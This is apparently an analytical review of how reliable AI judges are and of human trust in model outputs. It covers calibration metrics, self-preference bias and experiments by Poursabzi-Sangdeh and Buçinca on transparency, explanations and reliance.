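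Nagl and colleagues found a correlation of 0.76 between GPT-5.4-mini's scores on German law exams and the average of three human graders who marked independently. The judge had a detailed rubric and a model solution, and the comparison covered only 45 answers. Its scores were off by 10.8 points out of 100 on average, but the three graders' scores for a single answer typically spanned 23.9 points. On answers written by AI models, the correlation fell to 0.64. When the standard was the grade given by each exam question's author, the judge did at least as well as three of the five human graders on human-written answers, but worse than all five on AI-written ones.

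Some of the highest figures come from entity matching, the task of deciding whether entries in two databases describe the same thing. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (Ravideshik and Kejriwal, 2026) compares the judges' scores with the two researchers' own and reports rank correlations of 0.86 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.89 for GPT-4o and 0.92 for Claude Opus 4.7. But many of the 102 pairs of entries were easy to judge. The researchers gave matching pairs an average of 9.8 out of 10 and other pairs 1.9, so a judge could get a high correlation just by telling the two groups apart.

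The same judges did far worse when they assessed a matching program's decisions. Their AUC for telling correct decisions from wrong ones ranged from 0.12 to 0.87 across the test conditions, where 0.5 is chance. A user who had seen only the correlation of 0.92 would have no reason to expect this.

### Preference for AI-written text

Judges can also favour their own answers or those of related models, which researchers call self-preference. This bias is a particular problem when a developer uses a judge to compare its own models with a rival's. A broader bias towards AI-written text can have a similar effect.

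Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LitReview Arena*, asked 105 researchers to compare literature reviews without knowing who or what had written them. The researchers ranked the human-written reviews first among ten sources for overall usefulness. A Qwen3-235B judge ranked them eighth and ranked GPT-5.2's reviews first. Self-preference doesn't explain most of this difference, because the judge ranked the reviews by a Qwen3-235B model fifth, only two places higher than the researchers did. Differences in taste probably don't explain it either, since the researchers agreed with one another on overall usefulness 86% of the time. When Zhao and colleagues added expert-rated examples to the judge's instructions, the rank correlation between its ranking and the researchers' rose from 0.47 to 0.79.

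Checking the judge against a second judge model would not have exposed the bias. The Qwen judge agreed with a DeepSeek judge on about 75% of comparisons, but with the experts on only 55% to 62%. The scoring exaggerates this gap somewhat, because the judge had to pick a winner and got only half credit when the experts called a draw or rejected both reviews.

Nagl and colleagues found less sign of such a bias. Their judge scored AI-assisted exam answers 15.7 points higher than unaided ones, and human graders put the gap at about 14 points on a smaller sample. Six judges from several developers also ranked the competing AI systems in nearly the same order. This agreement is evidence against each judge favouring its own developer's systems, but it can't rule out a preference that all six share.

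### How researchers obtain a judge's confidence

The simplest way to obtain a judge's confidence is to ask for a number along with the verdict. Researchers can also run the judge several times and count how often it gives the same verdict, as Jain and colleagues did with their fact-checking judge. A third method uses the scores that a language model assigns to possible next words. If the model gives the options A and B the scores s_A and s_B, its probability for A is:

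p(A) = e^(s_A) / (e^(s_A) + e^(s_B))

The judge's confidence is the larger of the two probabilities.

Tian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared these methods on JudgeBench. They tested 14 models from 2025 and earlier, asking for a confidence from 0 to 100 and separately running each judge ten times per pair. They report word probabilities for eight of the models. The table gives the expected calibration error in percentage points for four models, together with their accuracy when they stated a confidence:

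| Judge | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Repeated runs | Word probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.9% | 12.1 | 7.2 | 6.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.3% | 18.0 | 34.5 | not reported |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1% | 26.4 | 34.9 | 34.5 |
| GPT-4o | 49.7% | 39.3 | 47.1 | 45.1 |

Most of the error came from overconfidence. No method was best for every model, and counting repeated verdicts increased the error for three of the four.

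Tian and colleagues probably overstate the judges' overconfidence somewhat. Several of their models scored well below 50% on a choice between two answers, and one scored 20%, which suggests that their scoring was stricter than counting one choice per pair. Li and colleagues, who counted one choice per pair, put GPT-4.1 at 71.7% on JudgeBench. At that accuracy, its average overconfidence would be about 9 points lower than Tian and colleagues found.

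### The TH-Score

Expected calibration error covers all verdicts, but a developer who accepts only confident verdicts cares mainly about those. Tian and colleagues therefore propose the TH-Score, which in its main version uses only verdicts with confidence above 90% or below 10%:

TH-Score = (e^(accuracy − 0.5) − 1) × percentage of all verdicts in these ranges

Accuracy here means the percentage of verdicts within the two ranges that were correct verdicts. For GPT-4.1, 38% of verdicts fell within those ranges, and 83.5% of those were correct. The formula gives a score of 0.397 × 38 = 15.1, but the published score is 7.55. The other published scores are also about half what the formula gives, which doesn't affect comparisons between models.

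The TH-Score rises with the number of confident verdicts a judge makes as well as their accuracy, so it can hide overconfidence. R1-Distill-Llama, a smaller reasoning model, scored 7.01, nearly the same as GPT-4.1. It made many more verdicts in the confidence ranges the score counts, but 29% of them were wrong, compared with 17% for GPT-4.1. The formula also rewards correct verdicts given with less than 10% confidence, which seems backwards, although a judge choosing between two answers should rarely be that unsure.

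As a remedy, Tian and colleagues had one model read the verdicts and explanations of the others before giving its own. When Qwen3-235B did this, accuracy rose from 77.4% to 86.3% and calibration error fell from 11.8 to 6.4 points. A simple majority vote reached 80.0% accuracy with a calibration error of 10.8 points. The result depends heavily on which model combines the verdicts. When GPT-4o did it, its accuracy stayed at 49.7% and its calibration error rose to 44.1 points.

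### Confidence in newer judges

Newer judges make fewer confident mistakes on hard questions. Li and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra was wrong on only 2.0% of the JudgeBench verdicts where it stated at least 90% confidence. But Gemini 3.1 Pro was at least 90% confident in 68% of its mistakes on the same test, so anyone who reviewed only its less confident verdicts would miss most of its errors.

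Studies of models answering questions themselves are only indirect evidence about judges, but they also suggest that better models aren't always better calibrated. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of 15 frontier models, the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. In a pilot study for *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), GPT-6 Luna had to choose the right legal holding from a list or decline to answer. When none of the listed holdings was correct, it still chose one 60% of the time, with an average confidence of 91%.

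Developers can correct a judge's confidence by comparing it with gold labels and fitting a curve that converts, say, a stated 95% into 80%. But a correction that works on one task may fail on another. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested this mainly with small judges on eight kinds of task. Platt scaling, a common correction, made the confidence figures worse in 34% of cases when fitted on a different task, and in 12% when fitted on 16 labelled examples from the new task. Li and colleagues had a similar problem with JEV, whose confidence needed raising on RewardBench and lowering on HaluEval.

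### Repeatable verdicts and reliable ones

An AI judge that gives the same verdict every time may still be wrong. Tiwari had each judge score every answer three times. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of answers, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92.3%. Although LLaMA-3-8B was more consistent, its scores were further from those of the human raters.

Repeated runs can give misleading confidence figures because they can expose random variation in a judge's verdicts, but not a bias that affects every run. If a judge reliably prefers the longer answer, it may choose it in ten runs out of ten and appear 100% confident, even when the shorter answer is correct. Rewording the instructions can sometimes reveal inconsistency that repetition does not. Li and colleagues found that JEV never changed its verdict in 96 repeated requests, but did so in 4 of 48 cases when they paraphrased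 the grading instructions.

### Finding the wrong verdicts

Ba and colleagues tried to identify the wrong verdicts among the majority votes of panels of 5 to 17 judges. Across five benchmarks, the majority contradicted the gold label on 19% to 37% of items. Their method produces a risk score for each item without using gold labels. It combines three warning signs:

- the panel as a whole is close to undecided
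- individual judges are unsure or depart from what the other judges' verdicts would predict
- verdicts change when the researchers swap the order of the answers or alter the instructions

The method converts each sign into a percentile, z, which shows how unusual the item is compared with others. It then calculates:

risk = 1 − [(1 − z₁)(1 − z₂)(1 − z₃)]^(1/3)

One strong warning sign counts heavily, so an item with percentiles of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.95 gets a risk of about 0.77, above the simple average of 0.65. The AUC for telling wrong majority verdicts from correct ones ranged from 0.63 to 0.79. On multiple-choice exam questions, keeping only the lowest-risk half of the verdicts cut the error rate from 23% to 6%. On the smallest benchmark, with only 40 test items, the error rate fell from 21% to 16%.

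An AUC in this range means that avoiding errors requires withholding many correct answers. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) reviewed studies of models answering factual questions rather than judging answers, and found that AUC usually fell between 0.70 and 0.85. They also simulated a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25% and an AUC of 0.71. To cut the error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the model had to withhold 52% of its correct ones. With an AUC of 0.85, it still had to withhold about 28%. Afrin and Shihab point out that correcting the confidence figures can't reduce this loss if their order stays the same.

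The same trade-off applies to AI judges, although the loss can be smaller. In tests by Li and colleagues, JEV's confidence was at least 90% in 3,744 of 4,850 verdicts, and 94.7% of those were correct, compared with 67.7% of the other 1,106. Discarding the less confident verdicts would cut the error rate from about 11% to 5%, but would also lose about 750 correct verdicts, 17% of all the correct ones, unless a person or a stronger judge reviewed the discarded ones.

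A user who copied a judge's confidence exactly would have the same faults. On the 200 general responses with no evidence to check against, GPT-5.4's confidence averaged 96%, while its verdicts matched 56% of the labels, so a user who adopted its figures would be overconfident by 40 points on average. Copying JEV's confidence on these responses would not help a user find the wrong verdicts, since its AUC was 0.498, no better than chance. To do better, the user would need other information, such as how often the judge had been wrong on similar responses.

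## Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al.: stated confidence and actual use of a model

Showing people how a model works is one way to help them decide how far to believe it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,800 participants in all. Their model predicted apartment prices and was not a language model, so the results are only indirect evidence about AI judges. But the researchers recorded both people's stated confidence in the model and how closely they followed it, and in one experiment stated confidence rose while behaviour stayed the same. They preregistered their main hypotheses before collecting the data.

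### One set of predictions, several displays

The model was a linear regression, which multiplies each feature of an apartment by a fixed number, called a coefficient, and adds up the results. The simpler of its two versions used only two features:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The predicted price of a one-bathroom, 925-square-foot apartment is $1,015,000, which participants saw rounded to $1.0 million. The other version kept these coefficients and added six features, including the maintenance fee and the distance from the subway.

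The researchers randomly assigned each participant to the two-feature or the eight-feature version, with its coefficients either visible ("clear") or hidden ("black box"). They picked ordinary apartments for which both versions gave the same rounded price. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference in behaviour between groups had to come from the display. Comparisons between simple and complex models usually lack this control, because the complex model is often more accurate as well as harder to understand.

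Everyone also saw all eight features of each apartment, so people with the two-feature version had information that the model didn't use. Psychologists call this the broken-leg problem, after a story about a model that predicts who will go to the cinema. Someone who knows that a person has just broken a leg should overrule the model's prediction for that person, however good the model is.

### Experiment 1: New York prices

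The 1,250 participants were US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Those with a model first practised on ten apartments. For each one, they saw the model's prediction, estimated the price and then learned the actual price. They then saw twelve new apartments without learning the prices. For each of these, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, rated their confidence in it and gave their own estimate. A fifth group did the task without a model.

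The table gives group averages. The first three columns of figures cover the ten ordinary apartments, and the last covers an unusual one for which the model predicted $1.5 million.

| Display | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Distance of own estimate from the model's | Error of own estimate | Estimate for the unusual apartment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, two features | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 | $1.48 million |
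| Clear, eight features | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 | $1.38 million |
| Hidden, two features | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 | $1.36 million |
| Hidden, eight features | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 | $1.25 million |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 | – |

People who saw the clear two-feature model were by far the best at guessing its predictions, as the researchers had expected. People who saw all eight coefficients were the worst, although they could have calculated each prediction exactly. Probably few of them wanted to do the eight multiplications this required for each apartment.

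The researchers had also expected people to follow the clear two-feature model more closely than the hidden eight-feature one. They measured this by deviation, the distance between a person's estimate and the model's prediction, and found no significant difference (p = 0.5). The result is precise enough to say that people followed the two models about equally. The averages differ by only about $4,000, with a standard error of roughly $6,000, so the true difference is unlikely to exceed about $16,000, little more than 1% of the average price of $1.2 million.

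People in every group that saw the model would have done better on the ordinary apartments by copying it. The rounded predictions they saw missed the actual prices by about $165,000 on average, while their own estimates missed by at least $232,000. Their estimates were better than those of people who had no model, but the improvement was only 50% to 60% of what copying would have given them, so in this report's terms they under-relied on the model.

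The unusual apartment tested whether people could also overrule the model when they should. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet, and because the model added $350,000 for every bathroom, it priced the apartment at $1,516,000. The researchers invented the apartment, so it had no actual price, but they were confident that the model's figure was far too high. People who could see the coefficients corrected it less than people who could not (p = 0.003). The researchers had intuitively expected the opposite, since anyone reading the coefficients could see where the extra money came from.

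A second unusual apartment, a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms, sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model predicted $1,190,000. Deviation from the model's prediction did not differ significantly between the displays, but people who saw the coefficients made less accurate estimates (p < 0.001). These results seem to conflict, probably because deviation ignores direction. An estimate of $1.4 million deviates about as much as one of $1.0 million, although only the lower one is a correction. People with no model estimated this apartment's price more accurately than people who had one.

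### Experiment 2: lower prices

Apartments on Manhattan's Upper West Side are so expensive that people from elsewhere might not notice when a model overestimates the price of one. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and divided the prices by ten, which brought them close to the American median. This time they predicted in advance that visible coefficients would make people worse at correcting the model's mistakes.

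The main results recurred in Experiment 2. The clear two-feature model was again the easiest to predict, with an average error of $12,000, against $20,000 to $26,000 for the other displays. People again followed it about as closely as the hidden eight-feature model. For the apartment with three bathrooms, which the model now priced at about $150,000, people's estimates averaged $146,000 and $136,000 when the coefficients were visible and $132,000 and $122,000 when they were hidden. The researchers had committed beforehand to the prediction that transparency can make errors harder to correct, so Experiment 2 is stronger evidence for it than Experiment 1.

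### The small gap in stated confidence

In both experiments, participants rated every prediction on a five-point scale from confident that the model was wrong to confident that it was right. These ratings are the study's most direct measure of trust.

In Experiment 1, people who were shown a two-feature model and its coefficients reported 0.25 points more confidence in its predictions than people who were shown an eight-feature model with its coefficients hidden (p < 0.001), but they didn't follow the predictions any more closely. Anyone who had only these ratings might have wrongly concluded that showing a simple model's coefficients makes people use it more.

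This result is weak evidence, however. The researchers had not preregistered a hypothesis about confidence and noticed the gap only afterwards. The gap was also small (Cohen's d = 0.23). At that size, a randomly chosen rating from the clear two-feature group would be higher than one from the hidden eight-feature group about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

The gap did not recur in Experiment 2, where the difference was not significant (d = 0.07, p = 0.30). Experiment 2 had fewer participants, but judging by the precision of Experiment 1, it had roughly a 90% chance of detecting a gap of 0.25 points. The true gap is probably smaller than that and may be close to zero.

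Even if the gap is real, a quarter of a point may be too small a difference in confidence to change anyone's estimates noticeably. The comparison is also between group averages, so it doesn't show whether the people who were most confident in a prediction stayed closest to it, or whether people were more confident in the good predictions than in the bad ones. The study is therefore an example in which stated confidence didn't match reliance, but it isn't evidence that such mismatches are usual.

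### From "trust" to "deviation"

In this study, the researchers manipulated a model's interpretability by changing the number of features and whether people could see the coefficients. They did not assign anyone to trust the model more or less, so the experiments can't show how extra trust would affect reliance.

The wording of the 2018 preprint makes the misreading easy. In it, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues labelled their hypothesis about following the model "Trust", treated small deviations as a sign of high trust, and reported no significant difference in "multiple measures of trust". In a later version of the preprint and in the paper published in 2021, they called the same quantity "deviation" and wrote about how closely people follow the model's predictions.

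The later terms are better. Under the earlier ones, people shown the clear two-feature model in Experiment 1 had more confidence in its predictions but no more trust in them, which makes little sense. The later terms also leave open whether a small deviation is good, as it usually was for the ordinary apartments, or bad, as it was for the unusual ones. The 2018 abstract uses "trust" to mean reliance, so its result doesn't show that transparency has no effect on trust.

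### Experiment 3: weight of advice and a "human expert"

Experiment 3 added a second measure of reliance called weight of advice. It is the distance people move from their first estimate toward the model's prediction, as a share of the full distance between the two. The researchers recruited 1,000 new participants and left one out of the analysis because of technical problems. They also added a group who saw the hidden eight-feature model's predictions under the label "Human Expert".

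In an earlier, smaller trial, participants gave a first estimate for each apartment and then saw the model before moving on to the next. Those with the clear two-feature model began giving first estimates close to predictions they hadn't yet seen, apparently because they had learned the coefficients. To prevent this, participants in the full experiment gave first estimates for all twelve apartments before they knew there would be a model.

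The average weight of advice was 0.64 for the clear two-feature model and 0.60 for the hidden eight-feature one, not a significant difference (p = 0.2). But the models differed in both the number of features and the visibility of the coefficients, so one effect could mask the other. An analysis in the paper's appendix separates the two and shows that people gave more weight to models with visible coefficients (0.64 with either two or eight features) than to those with hidden ones (0.55 with two features and 0.60 with eight; p = 0.001). In the corresponding analysis of deviation in Experiment 1, however, people stayed slightly further from the predictions when they could see the coefficients (p = 0.016). Transparency may therefore have had small effects on reliance that depended on the procedure and that the main comparison would not have detected.

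Participants gave predictions from a "human expert" a weight of 0.61, almost the same as they gave identical predictions from a "model". Earlier research by Jennifer Logg had found that people followed advice more closely when it seemed to come from an algorithm. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that their result differs because their participants gained experience with the predictions over twelve apartments. This is doubtful, because in the procedure they describe, participants never learned whether those predictions were right.

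Seeing the model's coefficients no longer made people worse at correcting its mistakes on either unusual apartment. The researchers proposed two explanations for this change and examined them in Experiment 4.

### Experiment 4: a warning about unusual apartments

One proposed explanation was information overload. People looking at a display full of numbers may not notice that a one-bedroom apartment has three bathrooms. In Experiment 3, participants looked at each apartment before the model appeared, so they had a better chance of noticing.

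The other mechanism was anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. In the first two experiments, people gave their final estimates with their own guess at the model's prediction still on the screen. For the apartment with three bathrooms, people who understood the model guessed high, while those who couldn't see the coefficients guessed lower, apparently because they wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout. Seeing these lower guesses may have kept their own estimates down.

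For Experiment 4, the researchers recruited 800 new participants, used only the two-feature model and dropped the guessing step. Half the participants saw a warning on two invented apartments. It told them that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual and asked them to take this into account. One was the apartment from the earlier experiments, and the other squeezed the same three bathrooms into 350 square feet. The average estimates were:

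| Display | 726 square feet (model: $1.5 million) | 350 square feet (model: $1.1 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, no warning | $1.43 million | $1.03 million |
| Hidden, no warning | $1.32 million | $0.92 million |
| Clear, warning | $1.27 million | $0.89 million |
| Hidden, warning | $1.27 million | $0.84 million |

Without a warning, people who saw the coefficients again stayed closer to the inflated predictions than those who didn't (p < 0.001 for both apartments). The two groups no longer differed significantly when they were warned. The warning also lowered estimates among people who couldn't see the coefficients, so it did more than offset the harm of transparency.

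The evidence that it removed this harm is stronger for the larger apartment, where the gap between displays fell from $110,000 to zero. For the smaller apartment, the gap fell from $110,000 to $50,000, and a rough calculation from the published averages and test statistics suggests that this drop could easily be due to chance.

### How well overload and anchoring explain the results

In Experiment 4, people no longer guessed the model's prediction, so they couldn't anchor on their guess. The gap between the clear and hidden two-feature displays for the 726-square-foot apartment was still $110,000, almost the same as the $120,000 in Experiment 1. This anchoring may have contributed to the harm in the earlier experiments, but it can't be the main cause.

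Some of the evidence fits information overload. In the first two experiments, people with the clear eight-feature model, which put the most numbers on the screen, were the worst at guessing their model's predictions. They also followed it least on ordinary apartments and made the least accurate estimates. The researchers looked for this pattern only after Experiment 4, and the loss of accuracy was slight, at most about $16,000 in Experiment 1.

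In both experiments, people corrected the model's prediction for the three-bathroom apartment least when they saw the clear two-feature display, which had only two coefficients and an adjustment. Overload explains this result less well, since too many numbers should have made the odd layout hardest to notice in the clear eight-feature display. Anchoring could account for the difference, since people who saw the clear two-feature display were the best at guessing what the model would predict.

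Persuasion is another possibility. A person may notice the three bathrooms, read that each one adds $350,000, and accept this as a reason for the high price. The warning would reduce this effect too, because it tells people to reconsider the feature that the model overvalues. The researchers did not track where people looked or ask them to think aloud, so they can't tell people who missed the problem from people who noticed it but were persuaded by the explanation. The difference matters because a simpler screen might help someone who is overloaded, but wouldn't help someone persuaded by a short, clear reason.

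Based on these results, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest warning people about unusual cases, asking them for their own prediction first, and hiding a model's internals until someone asks to see them. The warning is the only one of these suggestions they tested by random assignment within one experiment. The evidence for asking first comes from comparing Experiment 3 with the others, which also differed from it in how people practised and what they saw on the screen.

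### From coefficients to written rationales

The researchers studied one kind of model in one domain, with laypeople who used it briefly. All their evidence about correcting the model's mistakes comes from three apartments with too many bathrooms, all of which the model overpriced. The researchers also paid participants a flat fee, so participants took none of the risk that Jacovi and colleagues consider necessary for trust.

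The results do show that people can understand a model better without becoming better at catching its errors. That finding is not specific to apartments, and it is a good reason not to assume that an AI judge's rationale makes its users more careful. The results do not establish whether a rationale helps or harms, because a rationale differs from a set of coefficients in ways that could matter.

Anyone can calculate a linear model's prediction by multiplying the inputs by its coefficients and adding the results. An AI judge's rationale is more text from the same language model and may not describe what produced the verdict, so a user who has read it carefully may still be unable to predict the judge's next verdict.

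But a rationale can contain evidence that a user can check. For example, an editor can look up the dates in a fact-checking judge's rationale about the Suez Canal. Coefficients don't give users a similar way to check a particular price. A rationale could therefore help people catch more mistakes than coefficients did, or it could make a wrong verdict so convincing that they catch fewer.

The type of mistake matters too. Most people know that a third bathroom doesn't add $350,000 to the price of a tiny apartment, so once a warning drew their attention to it, they knew their estimate should be lower than the model's. An editor who is warned that a claim about a drug interaction is unusual may not know whether the judge's verdict on it is wrong. In three of the experiments, participants had also practised with the model and learned the actual price of each practice apartment afterwards. Users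 of AI judges seldom get such feedback.

The design of the experiments transfers to AI judges more easily than the results do. Researchers could show all participants the same verdicts, vary only whether a rationale appears and how long it is, and record how likely participants think each verdict is to be correct and how they use it. They should include enough wrong verdicts to measure over-reliance, rather than one or two striking mistakes.

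Warnings would be harder to apply to AI judges. In Experiment 4, every warning concerned an apartment that the model had overpriced, but a risk score like the one Ba and colleagues built for panels of judges would also raise false alarms, which might lead people to ignore it.

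## Buçinca et al.: when proxy tasks and trust ratings mislead

Testing whether an explanation helps people make better decisions takes time and money, so researchers often use easier measures. One is a proxy task, in which people predict what an AI system will say instead of making the decision it is meant to support. Another is a subjective measure, such as a rating of how much people trust the system. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested both in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* and found that both could mislead. They cite an earlier warning about ratings from Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, whose participants reported more confidence in one model but did not follow it more closely.

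Developers of AI judges are also tempted to rely on proxy tasks and trust ratings. A company choosing between two formats for a judge's rationale could ask users to predict the judge's verdicts, or ask which format they trust more, because both are easier than counting how many wrong verdicts users catch. But Buçinca and colleagues used a simulated AI that assessed photographs of food, so their results are only indirect evidence about language models acting as judges.

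### The nutrition task

Participants saw photographs of 24 plates of food. For each plate, the question was whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients. The simulated AI was right about 18 of the 24 plates, or 75%. Its six mistakes always came at the same points in the series, but which foods it got wrong varied at random.

The AI gave two kinds of explanation. One was a set of four photographs of other plates it classed as similar, from which people had to draw their own conclusion (inductive reasoning). The other was a list of the main ingredients it had recognised, to which people could apply what they knew about fatty foods (deductive reasoning). Either kind could expose a mistake. One set of photographs showed that the AI had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and one list included avocados and bacon when the plate held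 apples and beets. Everyone who received explanations saw photographs for 12 plates and ingredient lists for the other 12, in random order.

In the proxy task, people learned the true fat content of each plate and predicted what the AI would decide. They had to study the explanation because nothing else on the screen indicated when the AI would be wrong. In the decision task, people saw the AI's answer and explanation before answering the question themselves, so they could ignore the explanation. In both tasks, they rated the statement "I trust this AI to assess the fat content of food" from 1 to 5.

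### Opposite ratings in the two experiments

The researchers recruited separate groups on Amazon Mechanical Turk and dropped people who failed questions such as what colour the sky is. That left 183 people in the proxy task and 102 in the decision task, 65 of whom saw explanations.

| | Example images | Ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: trust rating | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Proxy task: correct predictions of the AI | 64% | 64% |
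| Decision task: trust rating | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Decision task: correct answers when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Decision task: correct answers when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People trusted the AI more with example images than with ingredient lists in the proxy task (p = 0.02), but the reverse was true in the decision task (p = 0.01). After the proxy task, 62% said they would prefer the AI with example images if they had to assess the fat content of food, but 63% of the people who did assess it preferred the AI with ingredient lists.

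Yet people were worse at catching the AI's mistakes with ingredient lists (p = 0.01). A researcher who collected only ratings in the decision task would have chosen this worse format. The trust ratings from the proxy task would have led to the better choice, but probably by luck, since people in that task predicted the AI equally well with both formats, including when its explanation was wrong (40% and 41%).

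The decision task also had two baseline groups. The 18 people who worked without AI were right 46% of the time, slightly worse than chance. The 19 who saw the AI's answers without explanations were right 68% of the time, compared with 74% for those who also saw explanations. Explanations also raised the average trust rating from 3.17 to 3.56, so trust and accuracy rose together in this comparison. A later meta-analysis, *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), also found a positive but weak correlation (0.194) between trust and explainability.

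The evidence that explanations improved accuracy is weaker than the paper's p-value of 0.02 implies, because the researchers treated about 2,000 answers from only 84 people as independent. Even with explanations, people were no more accurate than if they had copied every answer from the AI, which was right 75% of the time.

### Trust and reliance rose together

Because the questions were yes-or-no, anyone who answered incorrectly when the AI was wrong had agreed with it. People therefore agreed with 52% of the AI's wrong answers when they saw ingredient lists and 37% when they saw example images. Across all the plates, they agreed with the AI about 74% of the time with lists and 68% with images.

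So people relied more on the format they trusted more, but here their trust ratings were misleading about whether that reliance was appropriate.

The extra agreement hardly affected overall accuracy, which was about 74% with images and 73% with lists, because the AI was wrong on only a quarter of the plates. A format that lets more errors through isn't always worse overall, and with a more accurate AI, lists might have led to higher accuracy than images. If people kept agreeing at the rates in the table, the two formats would give equal accuracy with an AI that was right 83% of the time. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, people would be right 79% of the time with lists and 77% with images. This is only an illustration, since lists' 3-point advantage when the AI was right wasn't statistically significant, and people might treat a better AI differently.

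### Mental effort and the think-aloud study

Buçinca and colleagues think the ratings reversed because people avoid mental effort when they can. Participants in the proxy task rated the ingredient lists slightly more demanding than the images (2.94 against 2.79 out of 5), and 61% said the lists required more thinking. Since everyone in that task had to study the explanations, they may have preferred the easier kind. In the decision task, people could avoid the work by accepting the AI's answer. The researchers also suggest that harder explanations may have made the AI seem more competent. However, they report no effort ratings for the decision task, so this account remains a guess.

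The researchers also asked 11 people, mostly graduate students, to do the decision task in person while thinking aloud. They expected results like those of the online decision task, but the preferences reversed again. Eight of the 11 preferred the example images, nine said they trusted them more, and ten found them easier to understand. The researchers suspect that talking about the explanations made people study them more closely, as the proxy task had. If so, the think-aloud method, a standard way to test interfaces, can also misrepresent how people use an AI system when they are alone.

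Eleven people are too few to establish this. If people had no preference, at least eight of 11 would still choose the images about 11% of the time. The volunteers also differed from the online workers in education and setting. Many said that mistakes were easier to identify with images, but they accepted more of the AI's mistakes when they saw images, the opposite of what happened online.

Participants' comments suggest how an explanation can lead people to trust an AI without checking the explanation itself. One participant took the similar pictures as a sign that the AI "had data backing it up". Another saw that the AI had recognised a steak and concluded that it must know more about the fat in steak than they did.

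### How much one reversal can show

The differences in trust were small, at 0.15 and 0.24 points on a five-point scale. Each person saw only three wrong answers with each kind of explanation, so the gap of 15 percentage points in catching mistakes amounts to less than half a question per person.

Still, the reversal in trust is unlikely to be due to chance. A rough calculation from the published averages and test statistics suggests that chance would produce a reversal this large only about once in a thousand tries. The researchers also repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and report that the same main results were significant. They describe this replication in one sentence, without figures, so readers can't tell whether the effects were as large the second time.

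Collins (2025), in *Why I don’t trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*, complains that researchers in this field rarely preregister their experiments, recruit too few people and seldom share their data. Collins advises readers to change their minds only slightly until independent, preregistered replications find the same result. Collins does not single out Buçinca and colleagues, but the advice is reasonable for their paper, since they mention no preregistration and did the replication themselves.

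The cause of the reversal is also unclear. Besides asking a different question, the proxy task revealed the true fat content and withheld the AI's answer. Someone who knows that a plate contains little fat can see that an AI listing bacon has made a mistake, while someone who has to estimate the fat content may not be sure. Knowing the fat content could have changed people's trust even if they paid equal attention in both tasks. A proxy task that hid the fat content might have produced the same ratings as the decision task.

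The study also compared only two formats. If trust ratings were unrelated to performance, the better of two formats would still get the higher rating half the time. One case in which people trusted the worse format more shows that ratings can mislead, but not how often they do. To estimate that, researchers would need to compare ratings with performance across many formats and tasks.

### A similar problem in a fact-checking study

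Researchers who study AI judges can have trouble getting people to pay attention to the judge. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, used a language model, Qwen2.5-14B, to label claims from fact-checking websites as true or false. They first asked volunteers to decide for themselves whether each claim was true, with the judge's verdict and the evidence available. In three trial sessions, people often read the evidence and paid little attention to the verdict or its explanation.

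The researchers therefore changed the question for the main experiment, in which 208 people had up to five minutes per claim to choose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research. This let them study reliance on the judge, but it also directed participants' attention to the judge. By Buçinca and colleagues' argument, participants may have examined the verdicts more closely than someone who only wants to know whether a claim is true. The new question wasn't purely artificial, though, because an editor with a fact-checking judge also has to decide whether to publish based on its verdict or keep checking.

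Warren and colleagues also compared trust ratings with behaviour, but their figures conflict. Across all participants, people who trusted the judge more used its predictions more often (r = 0.425). Yet they also report negative correlations within each of the three groups that saw different explanations (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). These could combine into a positive correlation only if the groups differed greatly in both trust and use of the predictions. The researchers found no significant difference in either, so some of the signs are probably wrong.

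### Law-school questions: high trust and high accuracy

Later experiments include a case in which the most trusted explanations also worked best. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 science and engineering students ten questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Everyone saw answers from ChatGPT-5. The researchers chose questions on which it was right six times and wrong four times, and paid participants for each correct answer. They randomly assigned 20 people to each of four displays:

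| Shown with the AI's answer | Followed correct answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy | Trust (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% | not reported |
| Explanation by the AI | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% | 4.45 |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% | 3.80 |
| The AI's probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% | 4.00 |

People who saw the AI's own explanations gave the highest trust ratings. They also followed more of the AI's correct answers and corrected more of its wrong ones than any other group, and they were the only group to beat the AI's accuracy of 60%. Choosing the display with the highest trust rating would therefore have been the right choice.

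This is limited evidence for trust ratings. The differences in trust were not statistically significant, and the ratings put the other two displays in the wrong order, with probabilities above expert explanations. With three displays, ratings unrelated to accuracy would still put the best one first a third of the time.

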